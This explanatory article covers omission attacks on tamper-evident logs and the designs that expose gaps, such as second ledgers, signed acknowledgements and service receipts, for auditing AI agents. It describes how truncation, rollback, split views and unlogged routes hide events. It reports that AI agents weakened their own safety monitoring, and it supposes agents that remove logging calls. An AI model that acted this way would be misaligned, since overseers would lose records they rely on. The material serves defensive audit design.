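# Omission attacks on tamper-evident logs and designs that make recording gaps detectable

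## What does a tamper-evident log prove, and how can records go missing from it?

A tamper-evident log is structured so that anyone who holds a trusted summary of it can detect later changes to its entries. Businesses keep logs partly because the law requires them to. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach put the number of US regulations on storing and managing data at more than 10,000. Investigators also read the logs after something has gone wrong. Most of the cryptography in this field is aimed at people who rewrite entries, and it works well against them.

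Missing entries are a harder problem. If every signature in a log is valid and every link holds, a verifier (the party that checks the record and does not trust whoever produced it) can establish integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them. The same checks do not establish completeness, meaning that every event of a stated kind in a stated period has an entry. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors have long made a similar distinction, testing separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event has a record. An omission attack is any act that leaves an event out of the record the verifier sees without breaking the checks on the remaining entries.

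Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and an investigator looking into an AI agent's past actions may have little evidence besides these records. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks. Agreements between rivals to limit AI development would raise the same difficulty, because a company or state would be giving inspectors logs from its own data centres and would want to leave out any run that broke the limit.

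### Hashes, keys and chains

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. SHA-256, which *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) prescribes for a system of public logs, returns 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a year of server traffic. Computing a hash requires no key, so anyone can do it, including an attacker.

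Two other tools tie a message to the holder of a key. With a message authentication code (MAC), the writer computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and a checker with the same key recomputes the tag and compares the two. Since both hold the key, either could have made the tag. A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The writer signs with the private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key. A valid signature establishes that the keyholder signed these particular bytes, but not that the bytes describe what happened.

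A hash chain links the entries of a log by feeding each hash into the next:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

Every hash therefore depends on all the entries before it, and the latest hash, called the log head, summarises the whole log in a few bytes.

### A log with five entries

In this example, an AI agent makes five payments, of $12, $34, $9, $45 and $21, and a recorder logs each one. A toy hash function replaces the real one to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the payment, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, starting from a hash of 0. (The toy gives no security, since a payment of $106 would produce the same hash as one of $9. Nobody knows a comparably easy way to find matching inputs for SHA-256.) The five hashes are 12, 57, 94, 15 and 74. The recorder signs each hash with a private key and stores the signature beside the entry. The verifier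 recomputes the chain and checks the signatures.

| What happens | Payments in the log | Signed hashes in the log | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorder logs everything | 12, 34, 9, 45, 21 | 12, 57, 94, 15, 74 | Passes |
| Someone later changes entry 3 to $5 | 12, 34, 5, 45, 21 | 12, 57, 94, 15, 74 | Fails: entry 3 now gives 90, but the signed hash is 94 |
| Someone later deletes entry 5 | 12, 34, 9, 45 | 12, 57, 94, 15 | Passes |
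| The recorder never writes the fourth payment | 12, 34, 9, 21 | 12, 57, 94, 88 | Passes |

To hide a change to entry 3, the forger would have to replace the last three hashes with 90, 72 and 62 and sign them, which is impossible without the key. Deleting entry 5 is easy because none of the first four hashes depends on it, so the remaining entries still form a valid log. A verifier who had already seen the head 74 would detect the deletion, but one seeing the log for the first time would have no reason to suspect it.

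If the recorder never writes the fourth payment, $45, even checking the log against an earlier copy does not reveal the omission. The fifth payment takes the fourth place, the recorder signs 88, and no other head for that position has ever existed. If an intruder instead deletes the $45 after it has been added to the chain, the remaining payments are the same (12, 34, 9, 21), but the log still contains the old signed hash, 74. Recomputing the hash gives 88, so the check fails.

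### Merkle trees and their proofs

Hash chains are slow to check because a verifier has to recompute every link after an old entry to confirm it against the current head. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimated that a classic hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while their prototype returned a 3 KB proof.

A Merkle tree reduces the work. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then the pairs of pairs, until one hash remains. This root hash serves as the log head. (Papers also call it a "commitment" or "tree head", and IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) uses "checkpoint" for a description of the log's complete state at some moment.) The tree makes two kinds of proof short and quick to check, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* works through both on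 a tree with seven entries.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. For the fourth of the seven entries, the proof consists of three hashes, which cover the third entry, the first two entries, and entries five to seven. The verifier hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn to compute a root. If this root equals the log head, the proof is valid.

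A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged, with additions only at the end. Suppose the verifier kept the head from when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The proof needs four hashes, which cover the first pair of entries, the third entry, the fourth entry, and entries five to seven. The verifier rebuilds the old head from the first two of these hashes and the new head from all four.

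Both proofs grow with the logarithm of the log's length. In a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof on *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one hashes, which is 21 hashes or 672 bytes for the same log.

The proofs are efficient, but a verifier must already hold an entry to use an inclusion proof, and an earlier head to use a consistency proof. If a recorder leaves out the $45 payment and builds a Merkle tree over only the payments of $12, $34, $9 and $21, it can supply valid proofs of both kinds indefinitely, and none of them will reveal the omission.

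### Where a record can disappear

The evidence that a record is missing depends on where it was lost between the event and the reader.

A record can be missing because the recorder never generated it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents this in ordinary use of SWE-agent, a popular harness (the program that calls tools on an AI model's behalf and records what happened). SWE-agent allows the model one tool call per turn. If a reply contains three, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and tells the model to try again with one, but the saved record shows neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. No attack was involved, and all 19 records read as complete and orderly. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues counted 33 that would mislead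 a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. To test deliberate falsification, they added a hash chain to the record kept by another harness, aider, then made aider omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

Other records are lost before anything protects them, while they sit in memory or on a local disk. Many organisations send log entries to a remote server for safety, but Ma and Tsudik observe in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that the machine has to buffer them locally whenever the server is unavailable. Koisser and Sadeghi (2023) add in *Accountability of Things* that a constant connection is especially hard to guarantee when the adversary can manipulate the device. An attacker who can unplug the network cable can choose when the machine has to buffer its entries.

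Once entries are in the chain, the newest are the easiest to remove. Deleting entries from the end of the log is called truncation, as with entry 5 in the example. Ma and Tsudik consider it realistic because an attacker who has just broken in wants to erase the entries recorded just before the break-in, which are at the end. They found that the well-known chained schemes of the time did not defend against truncation, though later designs do.

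In a rollback attack, the attacker restores the log, or the whole device, to an earlier valid state and then continues recording, so the log keeps growing and looks current. In the payment example, if the recorder is returned to the signed hash 94 and then logs the $21 payment, it will sign 88. The resulting log is identical to one in which the recorder never logged the $45 payment. A verifier who sees only the final file cannot tell which happened, but one who kept the abandoned head 15 can detect the rollback, because the recorder will be unable to produce a consistency proof from that head.

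A record can also be in a version of the log that some readers never see. In a split view, the log's operator shows different valid versions to different readers. Certificate Transparency describes a system of public logs for the certificates by which websites prove their identity. Its 2013 edition stresses that Merkle trees avoid the need to trust logs blindly, because comparing roots exposes a log that shows different things to different people. The second edition concedes that a misbehaving log can evade auditing by showing different versions to different users, and concludes that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms exist. The mathematics is the same in both, but comparing roots exposes a split view only if readers exchange them, and neither edition's proofs ensure that they do.

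Finally, the action may take place outside the recorded path. Zhao constructs a teaching case in which a firm's AI agent emails documents. The agent's log is chained, signed and valid, and it lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signed log cannot show which of these happened, and without the gateway's records nobody would have noticed the discrepancy.

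Truncation, rollback and split views all conflict with a log head that existed at some point, so an outsider who kept that head can expose them. An event that was never given an entry, or that bypassed the log by another route, doesn't conflict with any head. Only another account of the event can reveal the omission, and Zhao formally proves this limit.

### Who wants the record gone

Researchers have designed logging schemes against quite different opponents, and a guarantee against one of them does not carry over to the next.

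Much of the early work assumes that an attacker takes over the machine after logging has begun. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) aims to protect the entries made before the takeover. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted server. It uses the current key to compute a MAC on each hash in the chain, then derives the next key with a one-way function and deletes the old one. An attacker who takes over at entry 500 gets the key for that entry and can derive all later keys, but cannot reverse the function to recover the key for entry 499 and forge its MAC. This property is called forward integrity.

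Even within its intended scope, the scheme has a weakness that Ma and Tsudik call delayed detection. An intruder can rewrite the text of old entries that the machine has not yet uploaded and recompute their hashes, which needs no key, while leaving the old tags unchanged. If a reader then copies the log and asks the server to verify only the latest tag, which was made with a key the intruder holds, the check passes. The server detects the change only when it receives the full log and checks every tag. The scheme also does not protect entries made after an attacker takes control of the machine, and Ma and Tsudik say no measure can unless a remote server or trusted hardware helps renew the machine's keys.

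Koisser and Sadeghi's scheme for smart devices targets a similar adversary, who wants to cover up an event that a device has already logged. The device sends a hash of each entry to a trusted notary, which stores about 8 KB per device per hour. Any other device that took part in the event can collect a receipt, in effect an inclusion proof, which stays valid even if someone destroys the original log.

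If an operator, the party that runs the recorded system, controls the recorder from the start, it can copy the first key before the machine discards it and forge any tag. It will seldom need to, because it can leave an event out, and the evolving keys will then protect the incomplete log as well as they would a complete one. Forward integrity protects entries made before the recorder was compromised, and in this case there are none.

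Crosby and Wallach thought an untrusted logger was the more realistic threat and designed their system for it. In their model, the logger alone writes and signs the log, and outside auditors check it by frequently demanding proofs. The events come from clients, who are separate parties. The system relies on them to follow the procedure when they submit events and to pass the resulting log heads to the auditors immediately. This is a reasonable assumption when a thousand customers use one logging service. But when an AI company runs both the agents and the log, the client and the logger are the same organisation, and no independent party knows that an event should have arrived.

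The recorded software can also be the adversary, so even an operator who wants a complete log may not get one. An agent with permission to edit code or configuration can remove a logging call, or it can act through a tool that nobody connected to the recorder. Neither requires a signing key or an intention to deceive. Engineers can prevent much of this by putting the recorder on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, though this does not stop an operator who administers both machines. Common agent software lacks even this separation. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and had another vendor's model re-judge each verdict. In all sixteen, the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept an append-only log that the running program wrote about itself.

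## Can a log show by itself that nothing was left out?

If one party writes the whole log, the log cannot show by itself that nothing was left out. Suppose an operator states that a person approved every external email its AI agent sent in March. In one case, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, with the same two emails, hashes and valid signatures. An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same answer in both cases, and either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them. The auditor can therefore say only that the log doesn't settle whether the operator's statement is true.

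Zhao states this argument formally in a model with two kinds of writer. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) keeps its own records and may omit an action but never invents one. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A rule for checking claims can return "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The paper's central lemma is that a sound rule must return "undecidable" whenever two possible histories would give it the same records and the claim is true in only one of them.

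Two corollaries follow. First, the rule can never return "supported" if, whatever really happened, one more forbidden action could have taken place without changing any of the independent records the rule reads. In that case, for every history in which the claim is true, there is another history with the same records and one hidden violation. Second, signatures, hash chains and log heads deposited with an outsider do not change this result, because they protect only the entries that the operator submitted.

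### What the proof assumes

Refuting a claim that a policy was always followed is much easier than supporting it, because one authenticated violation is enough. In Zhao's teaching case, the firm's policy requires each external email with an attachment to have a grant, which is a signed permission from an authorisation server. On 6 March the agent sends a document to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat window. The mail gateway records the delivery, but the server's log contains no grant for it. The claim that the agent followed the policy throughout March is therefore false, even if other records for the month are missing.

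This refutation doesn't need the agent's log to be complete, but it does need a complete log of grants from the server, because the violation is the absence of a grant. If the server's log had gaps, a grant might have existed without appearing in it. For another email in the case, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour in a storage migration, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable". Proving a breach of a rule such as "never email this address" would not require a complete log, because a single delivery record can prove it.

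The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, since software can write false entries as easily as it can omit true ones. The impossibility result holds without the assumption, because an operator who can both omit and invent actions has more ways to make two histories look the same. The refutation becomes weaker, because the evidence that the agent sent the press email includes the agent's own log entry, which could be false. The gateway identifies only an account, which people may also use.

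A sound rule must also be right in every possible history, which is a stricter standard than auditors usually apply. Financial auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors, and Zhao does not consider either practice. But an auditor estimating how many emails were missing would still need an outside list to sample from, because any statistic computed from the operator's log alone is the same in both histories.

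The premise that engineers can most easily make false is that the agent can act without leaving an independent record. They could route every email through a gateway that cannot be bypassed, or build a machine that cannot act until something outside the operator's control has recorded the action.

The same difficulty affects attempts to score audit logs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines an action coverage rate as the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. An auditor can count the recorded actions from the log, but has to learn the total from somewhere else. The paper rates integrity on a separate scale, which runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs, and even a signed log can have any coverage rate. Nian, Yuan and colleagues also concede that their measure for the phases of a run, such as retries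 and approvals, cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents that publishes its commitments on a blockchain. The paper explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The log's guarantee covers only events that have reached the recorder.

### Can a careful reader find the gap?

The lemma applies when an omission leaves the rest of the record looking exactly like an honest one. Real omissions can leave traces that an attentive reader might notice, such as a later message that refers to a missing one or a result without the command that produced it. Dai and colleagues measured how often readers notice such traces.

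The researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen short programming tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent. A script then made one change to a copy of each of 115 records. It removed a message, altered one (turning a failed test into a passed one, for example) or added one that never existed. The researchers revised the script until a model that saw the original and the copy side by side could not pick out the copy significantly more often than chance, though a second model later did so 61% of the time. Each reader saw one version at a time and had to judge whether it was genuine.

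| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the originals. The human readers found 16 of the 46 removed messages.

The results were no better when the harness had falsified the record during the run. Dai and colleagues returned to their 28 falsified aider runs and asked two of the models whether each record was faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with an omission as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged honest records more often (11 of 14) than records with an omission (8 of 14). Claude flagged all 14 invented sentences. DeepSeek flagged 11, the same number as for honest records, which suggests that it was not detecting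 them either.

From the same kind of record, the three models named the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, so they were not poor readers in general. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. When Dai and colleagues asked them to label which of the passages they cited had support beyond the agent's own words, they overstated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. Stronger models may well catch more of the careless edits, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves no inconsistency in the log.

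SWE-agent's accidental omissions were of that kind. In its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other 2. SWE-agent included the rejections in its next request to the model, but a later reader of the record would not see them.

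### A second record at two boundaries

Dai and colleagues found the missing calls only because they had kept their own record. A harness can write anything in its log, but it has to call the model to get a reply and act on a computer to get anything done, so they recorded both kinds of activity. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply. A monitor logged the processes that started and the files that changed on the computer, and in later runs also each process's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded or failed. The proxy and the monitor wrote to a ledger outside the harness's control, with its own hash chain and a timestamp from a public service.

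A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. It treats text found only in the ledger as an omission, and text found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. Each harness has its own file format, so each needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split its record into messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Some also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

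In the 28 aider runs, the comparison found all 14 omitted replies and all 14 invented sentences. This test was easy because the researchers knew in advance what was false. For a harder test, they altered 115 records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and checked them with rules written before anyone had examined those records. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they also decided on every exemption before any record existed. The first GPT-5.5 set covered three harnesses, and they later added the other two under the same rules.

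| Records tested | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Inventions found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 (see below) |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two harnesses added later | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek runs, the comparison falsely flagged 37 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, mostly because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model and so never reaches the model side of the ledger. It flagged only 1 after they read the records and added more exemptions. The GPT-5.5 runs, which had no false alarms, are better evidence because nobody could adjust the exemptions afterwards. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records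 with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged every one, so the absence of false alarms was not a result of lax rules.

The omission figure for the two later harnesses is less well supported. The scoring script the researchers had committed in advance could not properly read one harness's database export and found only 3 of that harness's 8 omissions. The researchers found all 8 after decoding the export.

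The last column covers only the search for invented or rewritten text. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records from the first three harnesses, all because of SWE-agent's dropped calls. It flagged 6 of 28 unaltered records from the harness cline because cline had stored long files in shortened form. Those differences were real, but nobody had hidden anything.

The search could still miss some omissions. It accepts any surviving copy of a text, so it reports nothing if one of two copies is deleted. It also ignores text shorter than 20 characters, which can include a command that deletes a folder. The environment side of the ledger lists every process, but the search does not check that the harness's record mentions each one, so an auditor would have to look for unexplained processes separately.

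Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to get 100 inventions past the comparison in two rounds. Under the committed rules, all 65 attempts with new text failed, while all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because those rules check only whether a text has appeared before. After the first round the researchers changed one line to fix this, and the revised version caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records. They did not run a comparable test for omissions, which would have been more useful for studying missing records.

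The environment side of the ledger revealed tampering even when the harness gave the model the same false information it recorded. In 14 runs, the researchers added code to replace the output of any failed test with that of a passed one before the harness recorded it or sent it to the model. Any false result therefore appeared on the model side of the ledger too. A test failed in 11 of these runs, and in all 11 the exit code of the test process exposed the change. The same check raised no alarms in 14 control runs.

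The overhead was modest. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it saved every rewrite of some files. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The tests covered only one operator and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

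Developers have not adopted the idea. Dai and colleagues graded their sixteen agent frameworks from 0 (no durable record, or one that the program itself rewrites) to 4 (a ledger that several parties keep), with 2 for a second record outside the program. Fourteen scored 0 and two scored 1. A language model did the grading, as in their earlier audit of the same frameworks. Two people re-examined a sample of that audit's verdicts and agreed with 26 of 33, slightly below the researchers' 80% standard. The sample did not include the verdicts on tamper evidence.

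### Signed acknowledgements

Checking one party's record against another's is a much older idea than AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers belong to organisations that do not trust each other. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Comparing two logs would reveal a message that appears in only one, but not whether one side had deleted the entry or the other had made it up. PeerReview settles this by having each side sign for what it has logged.

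If the payment agent's bank also runs PeerReview, the agent's node has to log the $45 payment before it can send the instruction. The payment becomes the fourth entry, with the hash 15 in the toy arithmetic used earlier. The node then sends the instruction with the previous hash (94), the entry's number, and a signature over that number and the new hash. The bank recomputes the hash and discards the instruction if the signature does not match. Otherwise it logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with a signature over that log entry. Each side now holds the other's signed commitment to an entry for this payment.

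If the operator later shows an auditor a log in which the $21 payment is the fourth entry, with the signed hash 88, the bank can produce the operator's signature on 15 for the same position. No single log can contain both hashes at that position. In the earlier example, where the recorder skipped the payment, no such signature existed. PeerReview forces the sender to create one, because the bank will not accept the message without it.

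A node might also receive a message and refuse to acknowledge it. The sender then passes the message to the recipient's witnesses, a small group of other nodes, which forward it and demand an acknowledgement. Since a silent node may just be slow or offline, PeerReview labels it "suspected" and withdraws the label if the acknowledgement arrives. It labels a node "exposed" only if someone can prove misconduct. Other nodes can refuse to deal with a suspected node until it responds, which gives it a reason to respond even without proof of misconduct. The witnesses also collect the signatures a node has given its different partners, so that it cannot keep a different log for each.

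The guarantee requires that, for each node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses follows the protocol. If the system must catch every violation, the number of extra messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the system to networks of a few hundred nodes. Haeberlen and colleagues calculated that accepting a small chance of missing a violation reduces this growth to logarithmic and allows far larger networks.

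PeerReview ensures that a log is complete for messages exchanged with a node that follows the protocol. It doesn't cover activity that involves no other party. For example, if an operator's machines train a model and send nothing to anyone else, nobody holds a signature that the log would have to match.

### Receipts from the service that received the call

PeerReview works only if both sides run it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the services an agent uses record its calls, so it needs no honest record from the agent or its operator. The agent's owner, who may be a customer of the operator, puts an encryption key into the authorisation token the agent presents with each call. After handling a call, the service writes a short receipt with the time, the outcome and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner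 can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log. The owner later searches the log for receipts with a hash of the token.

The operator cannot forge a receipt because it holds none of the services' signing keys. It also cannot remove a receipt from the public log, provided that outside witnesses sign the log's heads. In Figuera's measurements on a laptop, each receipt was 467 bytes and took about half a millisecond to create, not counting network delay.

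The owner can check that each receipt is valid, but this does not show that the set is complete. In Figuera's example, a log operator returns ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten pass every test. This can happen without dishonesty if the search index does not cover the field that contains the token's hash, or if the owner searches a different log from the one the service used.

Three remedies are possible, though Sello's first version includes none of them. The log operator could sign a statement that the search results are complete up to a given log size, which would give the owner evidence if the statement proved false. The owner could download the whole log and search it locally, which would prevent the operator from returning only some of the matching entries but would require transferring and searching much more data. Or services could send each receipt to several independent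 logs, so that hiding it would require the operators of all those logs to cooperate.

Even a perfect search finds only receipts that exist. A service may fail to issue one. Figuera recommends that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, so a crash between the two steps could lose the receipt. If the agent uses a different credential that the owner has never seen, a search for the original token will not find the call. And if the agent acts without calling any participating service, no service writes a receipt. Figuera calls this a suppression attack and suggests that designated services could issue receipts at regular intervals even when the agent is idle, but does not specify how.

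Receipts are therefore better at refuting a claim than at supporting one, because a single valid receipt for a forbidden action is strong evidence against the operator, while a search that finds no receipts has many possible explanations. The protocol is still only a proposal. Figuera puts its adoption by services in 2026 at zero and sees no commercial reason for them to adopt it.

### When both writers want the event gone

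All of these designs fail if the second writer helps to hide the event. In Zhao's model, two cooperating writers count as a single audited party, so the coverage corollary applies to their combined records. In practice, a verifier can judge independence by setting aside the records of everyone who might go along with the omission and checking which records remain.

Some cases that look well protected leave very little independent evidence. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway belongs to the same firm as the agent, and the firm's IT department exports the gateway's log. That log can serve as an independent record for a manager checking the team that runs the agent. A regulator checking the firm would have to set aside the agent's log, the gateway's log and the log of grants.

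Dai and colleagues face the same problem, because their ledger is on the operator's machines and they assume an honest operator. As a safeguard, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the first three harnesses' GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. This safeguard depends on the provider being a separate company. When an AI company runs agents on its own models, it is both operator and provider, so the provider's copy adds nothing an outsider could rely on.

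Haeberlen and colleagues call a node that conceals another's misconduct an accomplice. In their example, one node breaks the rules in a message to a second, which ignores the breach and sends only correct messages to the rest of the network. They accept that their system, PeerReview, cannot detect this, but argue that it matters little in practice because the honest nodes see only correct behavior. That argument is reasonable for a shared file system, where harm reaches honest users through messages, but much less reassuring for an agreement to limit AI development. Two companies that jointly trained a forbidden model could keep all evidence of it between themselves, and the finished model would matter a great deal to the other parties even though they had received no messages about it.

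Adding writers helps only if they would not all collude. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and notes that an action involving several services should leave several receipts, so an incomplete set would look suspicious. The paper treats this check as a useful clue, not a guarantee.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes that auditors of AI agents publish a grade for how independent they are in whom they act for, what model or platform they use, and where their evidence comes from. Under its model, an internal audit that uses the same model family as the audited agent and relies on the provider's logs finds nothing in the worst case, however diligent the auditors are. A verifier who distrusts every party to a transaction could instead install its own recorder, such as a network tap, but would then have to account for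 anything that bypasses it.

### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. As Zhao points out, the article does not say which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The Act does not require a second record, so a system could satisfy this wording with a log that only its own software controls.

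The duty does not apply yet. An amendment of July 2026 set it to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for six months, which protects entries from early deletion but does not address events that were never recorded.

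Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes both as serving Article 12. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026). Voting on its draft closed in February 2026, and it was at the final-draft stage by the end of August. DIN, the German standards body, summarises the standard's scope on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, as common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. According to an earlier ISO/IEC overview (2025), the standard also covers an information model for the logged events, and organisations should use it alongside a risk management system.

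The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. BSI, the British standards body, released its version, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), as a draft for comment in May 2026. In late September, the European committee still listed the standard as under approval.

The public summaries of these standards mention neither evidence of completeness nor an independent second record. Zhao was unable to read either draft, and a detailed clause could still require either. In the drafts Zhao did examine, the closest thing to a firm requirement concerns integrity. A working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, has drafted an identity system for AI agents that requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Its minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. Without the recipient, an auditor would struggle to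 match the agent's entries with a mail gateway's, even with both logs.

Zhao proposes that future guidance require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The second record should contain only the fields needed for the comparison and have its own limits on access and retention, since a full copy of an agent's emails would create a new privacy risk.

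## How can the end of a log be cut off, or a shorter version shown to one reader?

Every prefix of a valid hash chain is itself a valid hash chain, so a log of 100 entries still verifies after its last five are removed. A second record could expose the loss, but many machines keep their logs without one. Cryptographers have tried making these machines destroy their keys as they write the log, so that an intruder can't recreate the seal on a shorter version. Where that isn't enough, someone outside the machine has to keep a record of the log's length.

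### Keys that the machine destroys

Two teams, Schneier and Kelsey and Bellare and Yee, worked out forward security for logs in the late 1990s. The first version of Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) dates from 1998. In the Schneier and Kelsey scheme from the first section, the machine tags the chain hash of entry *i* with the key K_i, computes the next key as K_{i+1} = H(K_i) and erases K_i. An intruder who arrives after the machine erases K_100 finds only K_101, while a trusted server that holds the first key can check every tag. If the intruder arrives after the machine tags entry 100 but before it erases K_100, the intruder can still forge that entry.

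Bellare and Yee's scheme changes the key once per time period instead. According to Ma and Tsudik's description of it, the machine numbers the entries within each period and closes the period with an entry that states how many there were. If an intruder removes one entry from a closed period, the remaining entries no longer match the count, but removing the most recent periods entirely also removes their counts.

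Neither scheme protects the end of the log, because deleting an entry takes no key. If the intruder deletes entries 96 to 100 and their tags, the server finds 95 genuine entries with valid tags. Without K_96, the intruder can't add a new 96th entry, not even the closing entry that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme puts at the end of every log. The log therefore has to stop at entry 95, as if the machine had nothing more to record or had crashed. A later section examines the crash explanation.

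Schneier and Kelsey expected the server to notice the deletion the next time the machine made contact. This works if the machine continues logging, because its next entry will use K_101 where the server expects K_96. Ma and Tsudik object that a server cannot detect missing entries at the end unless it knows how many the machine had written. To know this, the server would need constant contact with the machine, or the machine would have to write entries at a fixed rate. A fixed rate suits few systems because events come at irregular intervals.

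How often the machine reports to the server is therefore a security setting. If intruders are likely to take over a machine once a minute, Schneier and Kelsey advise sending its entries at least once or twice a minute. They also have the machine register its first key with the server before logging begins, so that an intruder cannot delete the whole log and pretend it never existed.

### One running tag

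Ma and Tsudik's answer to truncation is to stop keeping separate tags. The machine computes a MAC for each new entry, folds it into a single running tag μ, and erases both the MAC and the key:

μ_i = H(μ_{i−1}, MAC(K_i, entry_i))

The log stores only the latest tag, μ, which depends on every entry so far. To check it, a verifier starts from the first key, recomputes the whole sequence and compares the result with the stored tag. The table shows this check for the log that loses its last five entries.

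| What the intruder finds after entry 100 | What the intruder does | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate tags | Deletes entries 96–100 and their tags | Passes |
| Only μ_100 | Deletes entries 96–100 | Fails: the remaining entries give μ_95, not μ_100 |
| μ_100, and an old copy of μ_95 | Deletes entries 96–100 and puts μ_95 back | Passes |
| μ_100, and an old copy of μ_90 | Deletes entries 91–100 and puts μ_90 back | Passes, at the cost of five more entries |

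In the second row, the intruder would need μ_95 to succeed. Deriving it from μ_100 would require reversing the hash function, and computing it from scratch would require 95 keys that the machine has erased. In the last two rows, the intruder needs no cryptography, because they may find an old tag in a nightly backup or may have copied one during weeks of ordinary read access to the log before gaining full control.

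Software in current use has this weakness. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes a module for AxoSyslog, a program that collects system logs. The module uses a new key for each entry, numbers the entries, and keeps one running MAC over the whole archive in a separate file on the same machine. Normal verification uses the log, the MAC file and the first key, which administrators store elsewhere. An intruder who had saved yesterday's MAC file could apparently restore it with yesterday's log and pass verification. In the module's iterative mode, administrators regularly copy the log, the current key and the MAC file to another machine. This offers some protection, because someone who breaks in later can't shorten the copies already collected.

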